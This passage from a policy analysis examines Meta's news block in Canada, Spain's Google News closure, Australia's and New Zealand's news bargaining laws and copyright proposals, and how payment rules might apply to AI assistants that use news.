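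The share of links in the 244 political groups that led to misinformation sites halved, from 2.8% before the block to 1.4% after it, although Parker and colleagues had expected less reliable material to replace the news. They identified the sites using a list from the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that rates websites. Their counts work out at about 570 misinformation links a week before the block and about 260 after. The researchers suggest that people who could no longer share newspaper links stopped trying to share anything that looked like news. Meta may also have blocked some of the misinformation sites. It says it blocks the domains it has identified as news outlets, and these might well include sites that imitate newspapers.

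A second analysis seems to show the opposite. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, studied the same event for the news agency Reuters. According to the Reuters report, carried by The Star as *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024), sources NewsGuard classes as "unreliable" accounted for 2.2% of likes, comments and shares in Canada in the 90 days before the block and 6.9% in the 90 days after. Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, called the result especially troubling. Meta replied that Canadians could still find authoritative information from a range of sources on Facebook.

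The share tripled, but engagement with unreliable sources may not have risen at all. Suppose that out of every 100 engagements with news sources, 2.2 went to unreliable ones and 97.8 to the rest. If engagement with the rest falls by a little under 70% and nothing else changes, about 30 of the 97.8 are left, and the unreliable 2.2 are now 6.9% of the total. The observatory measured falls of 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones, so an overall fall of about 70% would be expected. If NewsGuard's percentages are shares of engagement with all the sources it rates, which is the natural reading, the block alone could have produced the whole rise.

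That also reconciles the two analyses. Unreliable sources probably drew no more attention than before, and links to them may have become rarer, while the credible sources beside them largely disappeared. *Old News, New Reality* says that Canadians now follow politics on Meta's platforms through a "more biased and less factual lens". This is plausible as a description of the mix of sources, but the study measured engagement and awareness, not the accuracy of what people saw. In the groups, the researchers found a smaller but still decent volume of news rather than a surge of misinformation.

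Partisan pages were prominent by the federal election of April 2025. The Tyee (2025) reported that a single group was behind 31 of the most-viewed Facebook posts mentioning Prime Minister Mark Carney in one week, and that its posts about him drew more than 1.58 million views. Nobody has shown how many views such a group would have had if newspapers had been competing with it, so this example does not show how much the news block helped partisan pages.

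Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, worries most about people who do not look for news but used to come across it when friends shared articles. In *Networked News Publics, Disrupted*, he argues that the 78% who were unaware of the block either had not noticed that these chance encounters had stopped or had replaced journalism with partisan content without seeing the difference. He has no data to separate the two explanations, but the first fits the evidence better, because the second would require more growth in partisan content than the observatory found.

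### Visits, revenue and closures

The main criticism of the observatory's figures is that reactions on Facebook are at best a rough sign of what a newspaper earns from readers on its own site. *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* (Heer, 2024) compared visits to news sites in June 2023 and June 2024, using estimates from Semrush, a company that infers web traffic from a large panel of users. Visits fell 6.7% at the public broadcaster CBC, 6.2% at CTV News, 4.2% at Global News and 27.8% at the *Toronto Star*. French-language titles such as the *Journal de Montréal* were among the worst hit, while visits to the *National Post* rose 20.4%. Heer noted that none of the falls came near the 43% drop in engagement.

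*California's Proposed News Link Tax Now Resembles Canada's* (Harger, 2024) made a similar estimate for 100 leading Canadian outlets, using data from the traffic firm Similarweb. Total visits fell from 96.4 million in May 2023 to 86.4 million in September, and visits from Facebook fell from about 5 million to 264,500. Harger had a motive to find large losses, as an economist at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that was opposing a payment law in California.

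| Measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement on Facebook and Instagram (Media Ecosystem Observatory) | Early summer 2023 and 2024 | −85% |
| Engagement on five platforms (Media Ecosystem Observatory) | Early summer 2023 and 2024 | −43% |
| Visits from Facebook to 100 news sites (Harger) | May and September 2023 | −95% |
| All visits to the same 100 sites (Harger) | May and September 2023 | −10% |
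| Visits to the CBC's site (Heer) | June 2023 and June 2024 | −7% |

The engagement and traffic figures are compatible because Facebook supplied only about 5% of these sites' visits in May 2023, so even a near-total loss of Facebook readers directly reduced their traffic by only about 5%. The other 5% of the drop Harger estimated is harder to explain. Harger suggests that people who no longer saw an outlet in their feed may have forgotten to visit it, but the news also differed between May and September, and the estimate has no comparison with an earlier year or another country. The block therefore reduced large sites' traffic by somewhere between 5% and 10%, and by closer to 5% if the news was busier in May.

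Facebook was already sending news sites little traffic before the block because its referrals had been falling for years. The Narwhal (2023), an environmental news site, got 54% of its traffic from Facebook in 2019, about half that share in 2021, and 6% in 2023 before the block. PYMNTS cites a Reuters report that Facebook's referrals to a sample of popular Canadian news sites were about 35% lower in July 2023 than a year earlier. Much of the damage that publishers associate with the block happened before Meta imposed it.

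Outlets differed widely from these averages. A quarter of Harger's outlets had been getting at least 10% of their traffic from Facebook. The head of Postmedia, the newspaper chain that owns the *National Post*, told New Lines Magazine that readership had fallen by a single-digit percentage and that readers would find another route to the news. The journalism scholar Alfred Hermida explained in the Reuters Institute's *In Canada's battle with Big Tech* (2023) that young local outlets are in a worse position, because they lack a marketing budget and use social media to let people know they exist. Jeff Elgie, whose company Village Media runs local news sites, said he would tell the government to "keep your damn money and give us the Facebook traffic back".

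Harger tried to test whether that would be a good trade. A study by the consultancy PwC had valued a visit to a regional news site at about 13 cents. At that rate, losing ten million visits a month would cost the 100 outlets $1.3 million a month, or $156,000 each per year. Google's C$100 million, less administration, averaged $63,000 for each of the roughly 1,500 outlets that had applied. Harger concluded that most outlets would lose more than they gained.

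The comparison sets the average loss of the 100 leading outlets against the average payment to all 1,500, most of which are much smaller. On Harger's assumptions, the 100 outlets lost a total of $15.6 million a year, far less than the fund of about $95 million. For the industry as a whole to have lost money, the other 1,400 outlets would have to have lost an average of about $57,000 a year, or some 36,000 visits a month, and many small local sites cannot have had that many visits from Facebook. Canadian publishers as a group probably gained more from Google's payment than they lost from Meta's block. Some outlets lost more than they gained, especially those with large Facebook followings and few journalists, because the fund pays by staff numbers.

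Nobody has yet separated the effect of the block from everything else that happened to Canadian news. The best method would be to compare Canadian outlets with similar ones in a country where Facebook still carried news, which Parker and colleagues listed as future work. The data have become harder to get. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Bruns (2024) reports that his team wanted to study the Canadian block with a dataset of links that Facebook provides to researchers, but Facebook had not updated it since November 2022. None of the Canadian studies described here tested the block's effect on what people know about public affairs, which matters most for comparing a feed with an AI answer.

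### Spain without Google News

The closest case with a proper comparison group is Spain, which amended its copyright law in 2014 to make news aggregators pay for the extracts they showed and did not allow publishers to waive the payment. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News on 16 December 2014, shortly before the law took effect. Google's search engine, which was a larger source of readers for Spanish newspapers, continued to link to them.

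In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál used individual browsing records to study the closure, comparing Google News users with similar people who had not used it. The same news events and time of year affected both groups, so a difference that appeared after the closure is good evidence of its effect. After it, Google News users read about 20% less news overall, and their page views on publishers' own sites fell by about 10%. The first figure is larger because it includes pages on Google News itself. The loss fell on small publishers, while large ones saw no significant change in total traffic.

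The study also found that people replaced some kinds of news by going straight to their favourite newspapers, but they read less breaking news, less hard news, and fewer stories of the kinds those newspapers did not cover well.

Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found a similar result for publishers in *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020). The closure cut daily visits to Spanish news outlets by between 8% and 14%, with larger falls at outlets that had fewer visits and fewer foreign readers. Advertising revenue seems to have fallen as well. They also studied Germany, where, from October 2014, Google News required publishers to opt in. Publishers that stayed out saw no significant change overall, but the outlets of Axel Springer, one of the country's largest press groups, lost about 8% of their visits.

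The Spanish results support two of the Canadian findings. Harger's 10% fall is within the range that better-designed studies found elsewhere, and small outlets did worse in both countries. The results also qualify the claim that users carry on as before. Facebook's users had come mainly for other things, but people who had opened Google News to read news read less of it once the service was gone. The stories they missed were often ones they had no obvious second source for.

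### Where the block and the Act stand in late 2026

Meta has not restored news in Canada. It was still blocking links in early November 2026 (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains*), and no agreement had followed by the start of December. The Act is still in force, and Google's exemption from it runs until 2029.

Meta and the Canadian government came close to a deal in the summer. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) summarises the terms, which *Politico* attributed to an unnamed official. Meta would have stopped blocking news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the collective that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Act. The proposal was part of wider trade negotiations with the United States, which Canada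 broke off in August. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reports that in November Rachel Curran, Meta's director of public policy in Canada, still hoped to bring news back by the end of the year and thought the matter would "very likely" be settled in trade talks.

Under those terms Meta would pay far less than Google for the same exemption. On 2 December Unifor asked the minister to refuse any deal worth less than Google's annual payment. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026), a post on a Canadian media policy blog, argues that Meta would get news back for nothing and choose which publishers to pay for use in its AI products, as it already planned to do. In January a spokesperson for the minister told The Logic (2026) that the government had "no intention" of repealing or changing the Act. In November the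 minister would not discuss the talks. A parliamentary committee has since recommended that the government uphold the Act in trade negotiations and consider updating it for generative AI.

The CRTC could also bring Meta back under the Act, because a screenshot reproduces part of a story, and that counts as making news available. LITS, a group of local television stations, has asked the CRTC to order Meta to bargain, arguing that news never really left its platforms. The stations' examples include copied text, screenshots and video clips (Karadeglija, 2026). They also say that Meta has banned some of their pages while leaving competitors' pages up. Meta answered that it was not required to bargain. It had earlier told the CRTC that it blocks the domains, pages and accounts it has identified as news outlets, but it did not address what users copy by hand.

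The CRTC has shown little interest in acting against Meta. In December 2025 its staff wrote to Meta that they had "noted the steps that Meta has taken" and would keep monitoring, according to iPhone in Canada's *Ottawa Won't Punish Facebook for Blocking News Links, Regulator Says* (2025). By 21 November 2026, a legal challenge to the block had awaited a decision for 290 days, according to howardalaw. A company that blocks news in response to such a law can apparently let a good deal of it through before a regulator acts.

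### What carries over to AI answers

The Canadian findings about what users did in Meta's feeds are a poor guide to AI assistants. People and pages supply what appears in a feed, and Meta's software ranks it, whereas an assistant's developer decides which sites it may search. Screenshots kept news circulating because thousands of group members wanted to discuss it and copied it. An assistant has no such members. The nearest equivalent is another website that repeats a newspaper's story, but a company that feared paying for "any portion" of an article would have a reason to drop those sites too.

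NewsGuard's 6.9% is not a forecast for assistants either. Facebook users engaged with what was left in their feeds, whereas a developer can restrict an assistant to sources with good ratings or have it reply that it found nothing reliable. The same arithmetic applies to assistants, though. If an index holds 95 credible pages and 5 poor ones on a subject, and the developer removes 70 of the credible pages, the poor ones go from 5% of what is available to 17%, even if nobody writes a new false story. How often the poor pages then appear in answers depends on how the assistant ranks and selects pages.

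The Canadian evidence probably understates how much an AI company would lose by giving up news. Facebook kept its users because most of them came for their friends and groups. Someone who asks an assistant who won yesterday's election wants that one fact, and is more like the Spanish readers of Google News. But those readers knew their service had closed, while an assistant without news would still write an answer, and the user might see nothing wrong with it. The low awareness of the block in Canada suggests that people can fail to notice that news is missing, even when its removal is well publicised, if other content replaces it.

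A company that removed a country's news from its search index would face the same difficulty as Meta in deciding, site by site, what counts as news. When Meta blocked news in Australia in 2021, it also blocked state health departments and the Bureau of Meteorology, as Bruns recounts, and in Canada it missed some outlets that it should have blocked. Such mistakes could matter more for an AI assistant, because people also ask it about medicines and storms.

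The evidence from the block applies most directly to AI answers about local news, where sources are scarce whatever the technology. Soon after the block began, wildfires spread across northern Canada. In earlier years local outlets had used Facebook to tell residents where the fires were and which safety orders applied, but now their posts did not appear. Government accounts were still visible, but Parker and colleagues report that they were not enough to counter confusion or reach people in small, remote communities. An AI assistant that could not read the local outlets would have had only the same government notices to draw on when a resident asked whether to leave.

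## Which payment laws reach AI, and which proposals would

Australia's News Bargaining Incentive, in force since August 2026, prevents platforms from avoiding payment by removing news, as Meta did in Canada. But it does not cover AI chatbots, and Rita Matulionyte told PIJI in September that no other country had found a solution for AI either. Lawmakers and regulators have drafted several proposals, which differ in the uses of news they cover and in how easily a company or publisher can stay out.

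### How the Australian levy works

The Incentive is a levy with an offset, and it applies to whole corporate groups. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a group must run either a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search engine with more than 10 million. It must also earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian digital advertising on those services. Maguire (2026), in *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*, expected Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn to qualify.

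In April the government left out professional networking sites because LinkedIn had less power over publishers than Facebook, but it later added LinkedIn. By August the assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, was arguing that LinkedIn had gained users and that people shared more news there (Australian Treasury, *Interview with James Glenday, News Breakfast, ABC*, 2026). The Act still defines social media by interaction for "social purposes", which do not include business purposes, so LinkedIn may be able to argue that it should be left out.

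The rate is 2.75%. Older accounts give lower figures because the government raised it twice, from 2.25% in the April draft to 2.5% in the bill introduced on 13 August, and then to 2.75% in an amendment on 20 August, the day parliament passed the law. This history of the rate comes from CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a briefing by an American technology trade group that opposes the law. The government also narrowed the revenue the rate applies to, from everything a group earned in Australia in the April draft to only advertising on the covered services in the Act.

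A group that earned A$4 billion from that advertising would face a charge of A$110 million. Each dollar it paid to a large publisher would reduce the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar it paid to a small or medium one, broadly a business with turnover below A$50 million, would reduce it by A$2. It could eliminate the charge with about A$73 million of deals with large publishers, or A$55 million with small or medium ones. Mulino was comparing the charge with the cost of deals with large publishers when he said that platforms without deals would pay 50% more.

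To receive any offset, the group needs new deals with at least eight separate news companies, and no single company can account for more than a quarter of the charge. In the example, that limit is A$27.5 million, which the group reaches by paying a large publisher about A$18 million. Four large publishers at the limit would cancel the whole charge, so the other four deals could be much smaller. An earlier version required only six deals but capped each company at 16.67%, according to Fahey in *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*. A platform would have had to spread its money fairly evenly across at least six publishers to clear the charge. Under the final Act, a platform that signed token deals to reach eight might run into the anti-avoidance rules, which let the tax commissioner cancel a benefit if obtaining it was a scheme's main purpose.

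If a group pays the charge instead, the government passes the money to news businesses under a formula that UTS (2026) describes. It first sets aside a tenth, half for Australian Associated Press, the national newswire, and half for grants to outlets with revenue under A$150,000. It divides the rest according to how many editorial staff each registered business employs. Presenters and opinion writers do not count, and staff at small, regional or minority-community outlets count for 1.2 each, so a regional paper with ten reporters receives as much as a large city paper with twelve. Publishers that already have deals with the platforms can also claim from the fund, although some submissions had opposed this.

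Mulino roughly estimated that publishers would gain A$200–250 million a year if the platforms signed deals and A$350–400 million if they paid the charge. He gave these figures when the rate was 2.5%, according to PIJI's *Final News Bargaining Incentive draft leaves room for improvement* (2026). The higher range looks optimistic because it would require A$14–16 billion of advertising on the covered services at that rate, and all internet advertising in Australia came to only A$18.4 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Australia's news tax on Google and Meta* (2026). Maguire's figure of up to $215 million a year (about A$305 million if in US dollars) implies A$11 billion of advertising at the final rate, which is more believable.

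Dropping news no longer helps a platform because the charge depends on its advertising. In the example, a group that blocked every Australian news site would still owe A$110 million. The government planned this from the start. The Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive fact sheet* (2024) promised a charge on large platforms "irrespective of whether they carry news content". CCIA says this proves that the charge has no meaningful connection to whether a platform benefits from news. That is true, but any such connection would again let platforms avoid paying by dropping news, as Meta did.

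But the Act does not require platforms to show news. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that payments qualify for the offset if they support news production, even if they don't include a right to display the news. Meta could therefore clear its charge by funding eight publishers while still blocking their links, so the Incentive protects publishers' income much better than readers' access to their news.

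### Chatbots and AI answers in search

Under the Act, a search service must be an internet search engine that searches the web broadly and does not "solely nor primarily" use large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Johnson Winter Slattery adds that a search engine is still covered if it merely uses such a model to summarise or interpret results. So Google Search is covered even when it shows an AI Overview above the links, and the advertising Google sells around that answer should count towards its charge.

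A chatbot that answers only from its training is outside the Act. Assistants that search the web before answering matter more for news, and their status is less obvious. The better reading is that ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app are all outside, although KPMG describes the excluded services as those that generate answers "without conducting an underlying internet search", which might suggest that the Act covers ChatGPT whenever it runs a search. A covered service must also not rely primarily on a language model, and in ChatGPT the model chooses the queries, reads the results and writes the reply.

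Google's AI Mode is harder to classify, because the model writes the main response within a search product. The Act covers AI Mode if it is part of Google Search, but as a separate service it would look much like a chatbot. The word "primarily" could also matter as search changes, because an engine that gradually replaced its list of links with written answers might stop meeting the definition. Its owner could then argue that the scheme no longer covered it, even if it had kept all its users and advertisers.

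Narrowing the revenue base in August made it harder to extend the law to AI later. Under the April draft, a group with a covered search engine would have paid on all its Australian revenue, including subscriptions to its AI assistant. Now Google owes nothing on Gemini subscriptions. Even if parliament deleted the language-model exclusion, an AI company that relies on subscriptions would owe nothing, because its advertising revenue would not reach A$250 million. To charge such a company, parliament would have to change both the definition and the revenue base.

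AI deals might still count towards the offset, because the Act recognises payments by any company in the group in connection with news that the group makes publicly available online. If LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, falls under the Act, Microsoft could plausibly set what it pays to use Nine's content in Copilot against LinkedIn's charge. Google could do the same with a news deal for Gemini. The tax office may take a narrower view. If it does not, the Incentive will modestly encourage AI licensing, but only by companies that also run a large search engine or social network, which excludes OpenAI.

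### Why Australia kept AI separate

Small publishers had asked for AI companies to be included. *Include OpenAI in Australia's news bargaining incentive, local publishers say* (Sinha, 2026) reports submissions from the Local and Independent News Association (LINA) and the Community Broadcasting Association of Australia. LINA objected to leaving out services without significant advertising revenue, since a chatbot can shape how people reach news without selling advertisements. By contrast, it said, Pinterest relies on advertising, but people don't go there for news. The broadcasters' association wanted the law to cover AI companies immediately, or at least to include a mechanism for adding them as soon as practicable.

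Others thought the definitions would become outdated. The Law Council of Australia's *News bargaining incentive* (2025) called the fixed categories of "social media" and "search" unnecessarily rigid. In parliament, the independent MP Sophie Scamps passed on a similar warning from the Digital Publishers Alliance about large language models, and asked for a way to update the definitions (Scamps, in *Holding Big Tech Accountable*). The media researchers at UTS complained that the government was asking people to trust its separate plan for AI when AI "could be part of this package".

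One of the government's two reasons for its choice was bargaining power. In a statement released with the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino on RN Breakfast* (2026), it said the Incentive was for platforms that are "unavoidable trading partners" of news publishers. A publisher can hardly do without Google, but it can probably do without a chatbot that sends it few readers. Nearly one in ten Australians use such tools for news, according to a University of Canberra report that PIJI cites. The main problem with chatbots is that companies can take articles without permission, and copyright law is a more natural remedy for that than a charge on market power.

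Mulino's other reason was that the Incentive deals with platforms that "share news in its existing form", while a separate process looks at how AI might use news "to produce something new". He told reporters the government had "consciously separated" the two. The distinction works for a link on Facebook or an answer in Claude, but it fails for AI Overviews, which produce something new inside a service that the Act already covers. Google's charge is the same whether its search page sends readers to a newspaper or answers their questions so fully that they never visit one.

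Media scholar James Meese called the absence of AI a "missed opportunity" but defended the government for waiting, arguing that one well-drafted law might be better than two partial ones. Matulionyte thought even the government's plan to present AI copyright legislation in early 2027 was unrealistically fast.

American trade groups opposed any law. The National Foreign Trade Council, whose members include Meta, called the Incentive a discriminatory and retroactive digital services tax. CCIA argued that it breaches the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, which forbids governments from making an advantage conditional on buying domestic content. Mulino replied, in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026), that the thresholds apply regardless of a platform's nationality and that the Incentive also covers TikTok. This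 answers the charge that it singles out American companies, but it is a weaker reply to CCIA's narrower argument, because a platform earns the offset only by paying Australian news businesses. UTS suspects that American objections helped shape the final design. Extending the Incentive to AI would meet the same resistance, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American.

### New Zealand's draft clauses for AI

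New Zealand has made the most detailed attempt to fit AI into a bargaining code. Its Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, introduced in 2023, originally covered platforms that make news available. While a parliamentary committee considered the bill, government drafters wrote amendments to cover AI companies. The committee's report, the New Zealand Parliament's *Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill* (2024), prints them in full. Unlike the Australian levy, the amendments deal with training and AI answers separately.

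A company would come under the bill for training if it offered an AI service to people in New Zealand and had trained the underlying system on news. The bill would apply "regardless of whether those outputs involve making news content available", so it would cover even a chatbot that refused to discuss current events. The duty to bargain over training would fall on the company that trained the model, even if another company ran the service in New Zealand. If a local bank used an American model in its customer assistant, publishers would bargain over training with the American developer. The draft also covered businesses that were still training a model for a service they had not yet launched.

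Under the drafters' substitution test for answers, an AI service would make news available if it used an article, directly or indirectly, to write something that replaced it. An answer replaces an article if someone who reads the answer first "would be significantly less likely to then view the news content". If a local paper reports that a council has voted to close a swimming pool, an assistant that gives the vote, the reasons and the closing date has probably written a substitute. An assistant that only says the paper has a story on the pool and links to it probably has not, although the bill's older wording also covered anyone who helps people reach news through an index.

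The substitution test fits publishers' complaints better than a rule about links, but it would be hard to apply. To show that an AI answer makes readers less likely to open the article, a publisher would need data on what users do after reading the answer, and the AI company holds most of those data. The bill partly addressed this by letting the regulator demand information and documents. The same power would have helped a publisher find out whether a company had trained on its work.

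Under these clauses, a company could avoid bargaining over answers by leaving news out of them, but to avoid bargaining over training it would have to replace its model with one trained without news. The draft also banned retaliation against news businesses that used the law, which might have made it riskier to drop a publisher for asking to be paid.

The committee could not agree on whether to recommend the amendments. In May 2024 it recommended that the bill not pass, although 69% of the submissions that took a clear view supported it. Some platforms had said they would reconsider their investments in New Zealand if it became law. The New Zealand Parliament's status page, *Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill* (2026), still listed the bill at its second reading in mid-2026.

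### Australia's copyright options

The separate process Mulino referred to is copyright reform. In October 2025 the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let AI companies train on published works without permission or payment. Its advisers were then weighing a paid collective licensing framework against voluntary deals (Region, 2025). In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should use Australian work, including news, to train AI "without the artist's control" (AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026)). According to *No free pass for AI*, a note by the law firm Hamilton Locke, the government was considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing, with a draft law expected in early 2027.

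Publishers could opt out of an extended collective licence but not a statutory one. Voluntary licensing would leave things largely as they are. Matulionyte also described a fund outside copyright law. AI companies would pay into it, and a government or independent body would distribute the money to the news industry. She thought a mixture could work, provided it left room for direct deals and opt-outs.

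In September 2026, leaked proposals suggested that the government might allow training on local content after all, as Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported. Publishers and other copyright owners described the plan they feared in a letter to Albanese, which the News/Media Alliance (2026) released on 19 October. AI developers would receive a safe harbour, meaning protection from copyright claims, if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. The copyright owners object that this would let companies take work without permission by default, lower the price of licences and destroy the voluntary market. They also reject opt-outs through registries or robots.txt as burdensome or unworkable.

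The plan resembles the Incentive, but publishers would give up more under it. A search engine that signs eight deals under the Incentive clears its charge but gains no right to copy articles from other newspapers. Under the reported safe harbour, a publisher with no deal could lose its right to sue over the use of its work. But the voluntary market that the letter defends has so far paid few small publishers, and a fund that distributed money by headcount would reach them. The dispute is largely between owners who can sell their work individually and those who would benefit from even a small guaranteed payment.

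In late November a parliamentary inquiry backed finding a new way to pay Australian artists whose work AI companies use for training, with support from the opposition Coalition. The music industry still opposed any change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). Support from both main parties makes some form of legislation more likely, but does not settle whether publishers will be able to refuse such use.

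### Licences, opt-outs and inquiries elsewhere

India has the clearest proposal for a statutory licence. In December 2025 a committee set up by its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed letting AI developers train on any work they can lawfully access, with no right for owners to refuse. Developers would pay a share of the revenue from their commercial systems as royalties to one central body, which would distribute them. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, dissented and preferred a royalty-free exception with an opt-out.

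A developer would save little by leaving out newspapers while still training on books and music, because the royalty depends on revenue and the licence covers every kind of copyrighted work. But the licence is for training, so it would not clearly settle what a company owes when its assistant looks up this morning's article.

A 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended a similar approach, combining a new exception for AI training with a right to payment that owners could not waive. In a non-binding resolution in early 2026, the Parliament instead opposed a general licence that would let companies train in return for a flat fee, and asked that news publishers be able to refuse. Publishers who can negotiate on their own have little reason to want a compulsory price, and they argued for control in the EU much as they did in Australia.

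Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) approached the issue through Google's power over search. In October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status, which allows the regulator to set rules for the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search results. Until then, a newspaper could keep its articles out of AI summaries only by also limiting how they appeared in search, and most could not do without the visits they would lose. The separate setting that Google had opened to all site owners by September 2026 offers a similar choice.

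A rule of this kind does not require anyone to pay, but it lets publishers withhold their content. Without that power, they are unlikely to negotiate payment for AI summaries. The rule's reach is also limited, because the CMA's designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant.

South Africa's Competition Commission finished a market inquiry into media and digital platforms in November 2025. A market inquiry investigates a whole sector and can end in binding remedies or negotiated commitments. The outcome included a support package from Google worth R688 million over five years. For AI companies, which the inquiry also examined, the remedies centred on control over content and help for newsrooms. A regulator can therefore include AI companies in a news inquiry without new legislation, but doing so does not by itself set a price for the news they use.

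Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 that would let copyright owners forbid the use of their work for training and claim payment when companies do use it. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. In Canada, the only step towards covering AI is the parliamentary committee's recommendation to consider updating the Online News Act.

### The designs compared

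The table gives each design's answers to the same three questions. "Escape" means avoiding the payment by no longer using or showing news.

| Design and status | Training, retrieval or both? | Can the company escape by excluding news? | Can the publisher refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy with offset: Australia's Incentive, in force since August 2026 | Neither directly; it covers search engines that add AI summaries, but not chatbots | No | Yes, and it can still claim from the fund |
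| Bargaining code: New Zealand's AI clauses, drafted by May 2024, not adopted | Both | For answers, yes; for training, only with a new model | Yes, it chooses whether to take part |
| Statutory licence: India's proposal of December 2025 | Training | Hardly, if it still trains on other copyrighted work | No |
| Extended collective licence: an Australian option, draft law due in early 2027 | Training; retrieval undecided | Probably, if fees depend on use | Yes, by opting out |
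| Safe harbour for payments or deals: an Australian option reported in September 2026 | Training; retrieval undecided | Depends on how the fund sets its fees | Only if the law includes an opt-out |
| Competition rule: the CMA's proposal of January 2026 | Mainly retrieval, in Google Search | No payment to escape | Yes |
| Market inquiry: South Africa, concluded in November 2025 | Both, through controls | No set payment from AI companies | Yes, where the controls work |
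| Copyright bill: Brazil, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Training | Yes | Yes |

Extending a levy to chatbots would raise money but would not guarantee that assistants could use news, and a statutory licence for training would not cover retrieval. Legislators could combine a levy with a licence for retrieval, so that AI companies would save nothing by dropping news and publishers could not withdraw it. This combination would do the most to keep credible reporting available to AI systems, but publishers would lose the control over their work that they have defended in Australia and Europe.

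## Would AI companies license news, pay a charge or exclude it

Meta has blocked news in Canada since 2023 to avoid paying for it. Yet it has agreed to pay the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, News Corp, up to $50 million a year to use News Corp's journalism in Meta's AI products. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), the trade magazine Press Gazette's running list, reported the deal. Meta evidently values news differently in an assistant than in a feed.

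The bargaining model that fits Google and Meta's older disputes also applies to AI, with different numbers. As before, L is the company's yearly loss without news, M is the publishers' loss if it drops them, and T is a charge it owes whether or not it drops them. Without T, the company pays the publishers (L − M)/2 if they split the gains from a deal equally.

### What an assistant loses without news

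A company risks little by threatening to stop retrieving news, but it would lose more by carrying out the threat. Its assistant would get many questions about current events wrong, and a user who gets a wrong election result can switch to a competitor's assistant. L is therefore probably larger for an assistant than for Facebook. The News Corp deal is weak evidence for this, because its value is given only as "up to" a figure and the contract may also spare Meta a lawsuit. L is still limited, since most people use chatbots mainly for purposes other than news.

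A company's choice also depends on what its competitors do. Suppose a country requires every assistant to pay 100 for its news. A company that drops news while the others keep it loses 200, because its users switch. If the others have dropped news as well, it loses only 50, because its users have nowhere better to go. So a company should pay if it expects the others to pay, and drop news if it expects them to drop it. Once all of them had made the same choice, none would gain by changing it alone. It is easier to imagine every company dropping news in a concentrated market. PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026) reports that France's competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more than 84% of the world market for AI agents. An agreement among them to drop news would probably break competition law, but each could wait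 to see what the others did.

A company can also drop only the outlets that a law covers, which are usually domestic. Its assistant could still answer questions about an election in that country by reading foreign newspapers, international news agencies, Wikipedia and the election authority's website. If losing all news would cost the company 200 but losing the domestic press would cost only 60, the company would respond to a demand for 100 by excluding the domestic press and keeping everything else. Partial exclusion seems much more likely than an assistant with no news at all, but this is an inference, since no AI company has published an estimate of L for an assistant.

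Google could also turn off AI summaries for news questions in search and show links as it used to. It might lose very little by doing so. Researchers at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. AI Overviews did not measurably improve how they rated their searches, and did not change clicks on advertisements. The experiment could not show whether Google would lose users to ChatGPT over several years without its summaries. A chatbot has no page of links to fall back on, so its owner would lose more by excluding news.

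### When AI answers take a publisher's readers

The same experiment found that AI Overviews cut clicks from Google to other websites by 39.8%. If AI answers replace visits in this way, publishers would gain readers if the answers disappeared, and M would be negative.

Some people in the industry accept that AI products substitute for original sources. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that using chatbots "has substituted" for visiting the original sources. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports that the remarks came to light in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against both companies.

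If L is 100 and M is −30, the equal split is a payment of 65. Publishers would refuse anything below 30, because the answers cost them that much in lost readers. If L were only 20, the company would pay at most 20, so no price would suit both sides and the publishers would be right to refuse a deal.

But M is negative only for publishers as a group. A newspaper that opts out alone does not get its readers back, because the AI summary draws on its competitors instead, and the newspaper loses its link in the answer. Each publisher therefore has a reason to accept a price that they should all refuse together. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, told the World News Media Congress that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" (Reuters Institute, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*). Competition law often prevents rivals from agreeing to refuse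 together, so publishers may need a statute before they can do so.

Finer controls would help publishers that have something unique to sell. Google's opt-out from its AI search features applies to a whole site. Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to offer a page-by-page opt-out by 3 March 2027. A newspaper could then keep its investigations out of AI answers and leave its routine reports in.

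### What one publisher can charge

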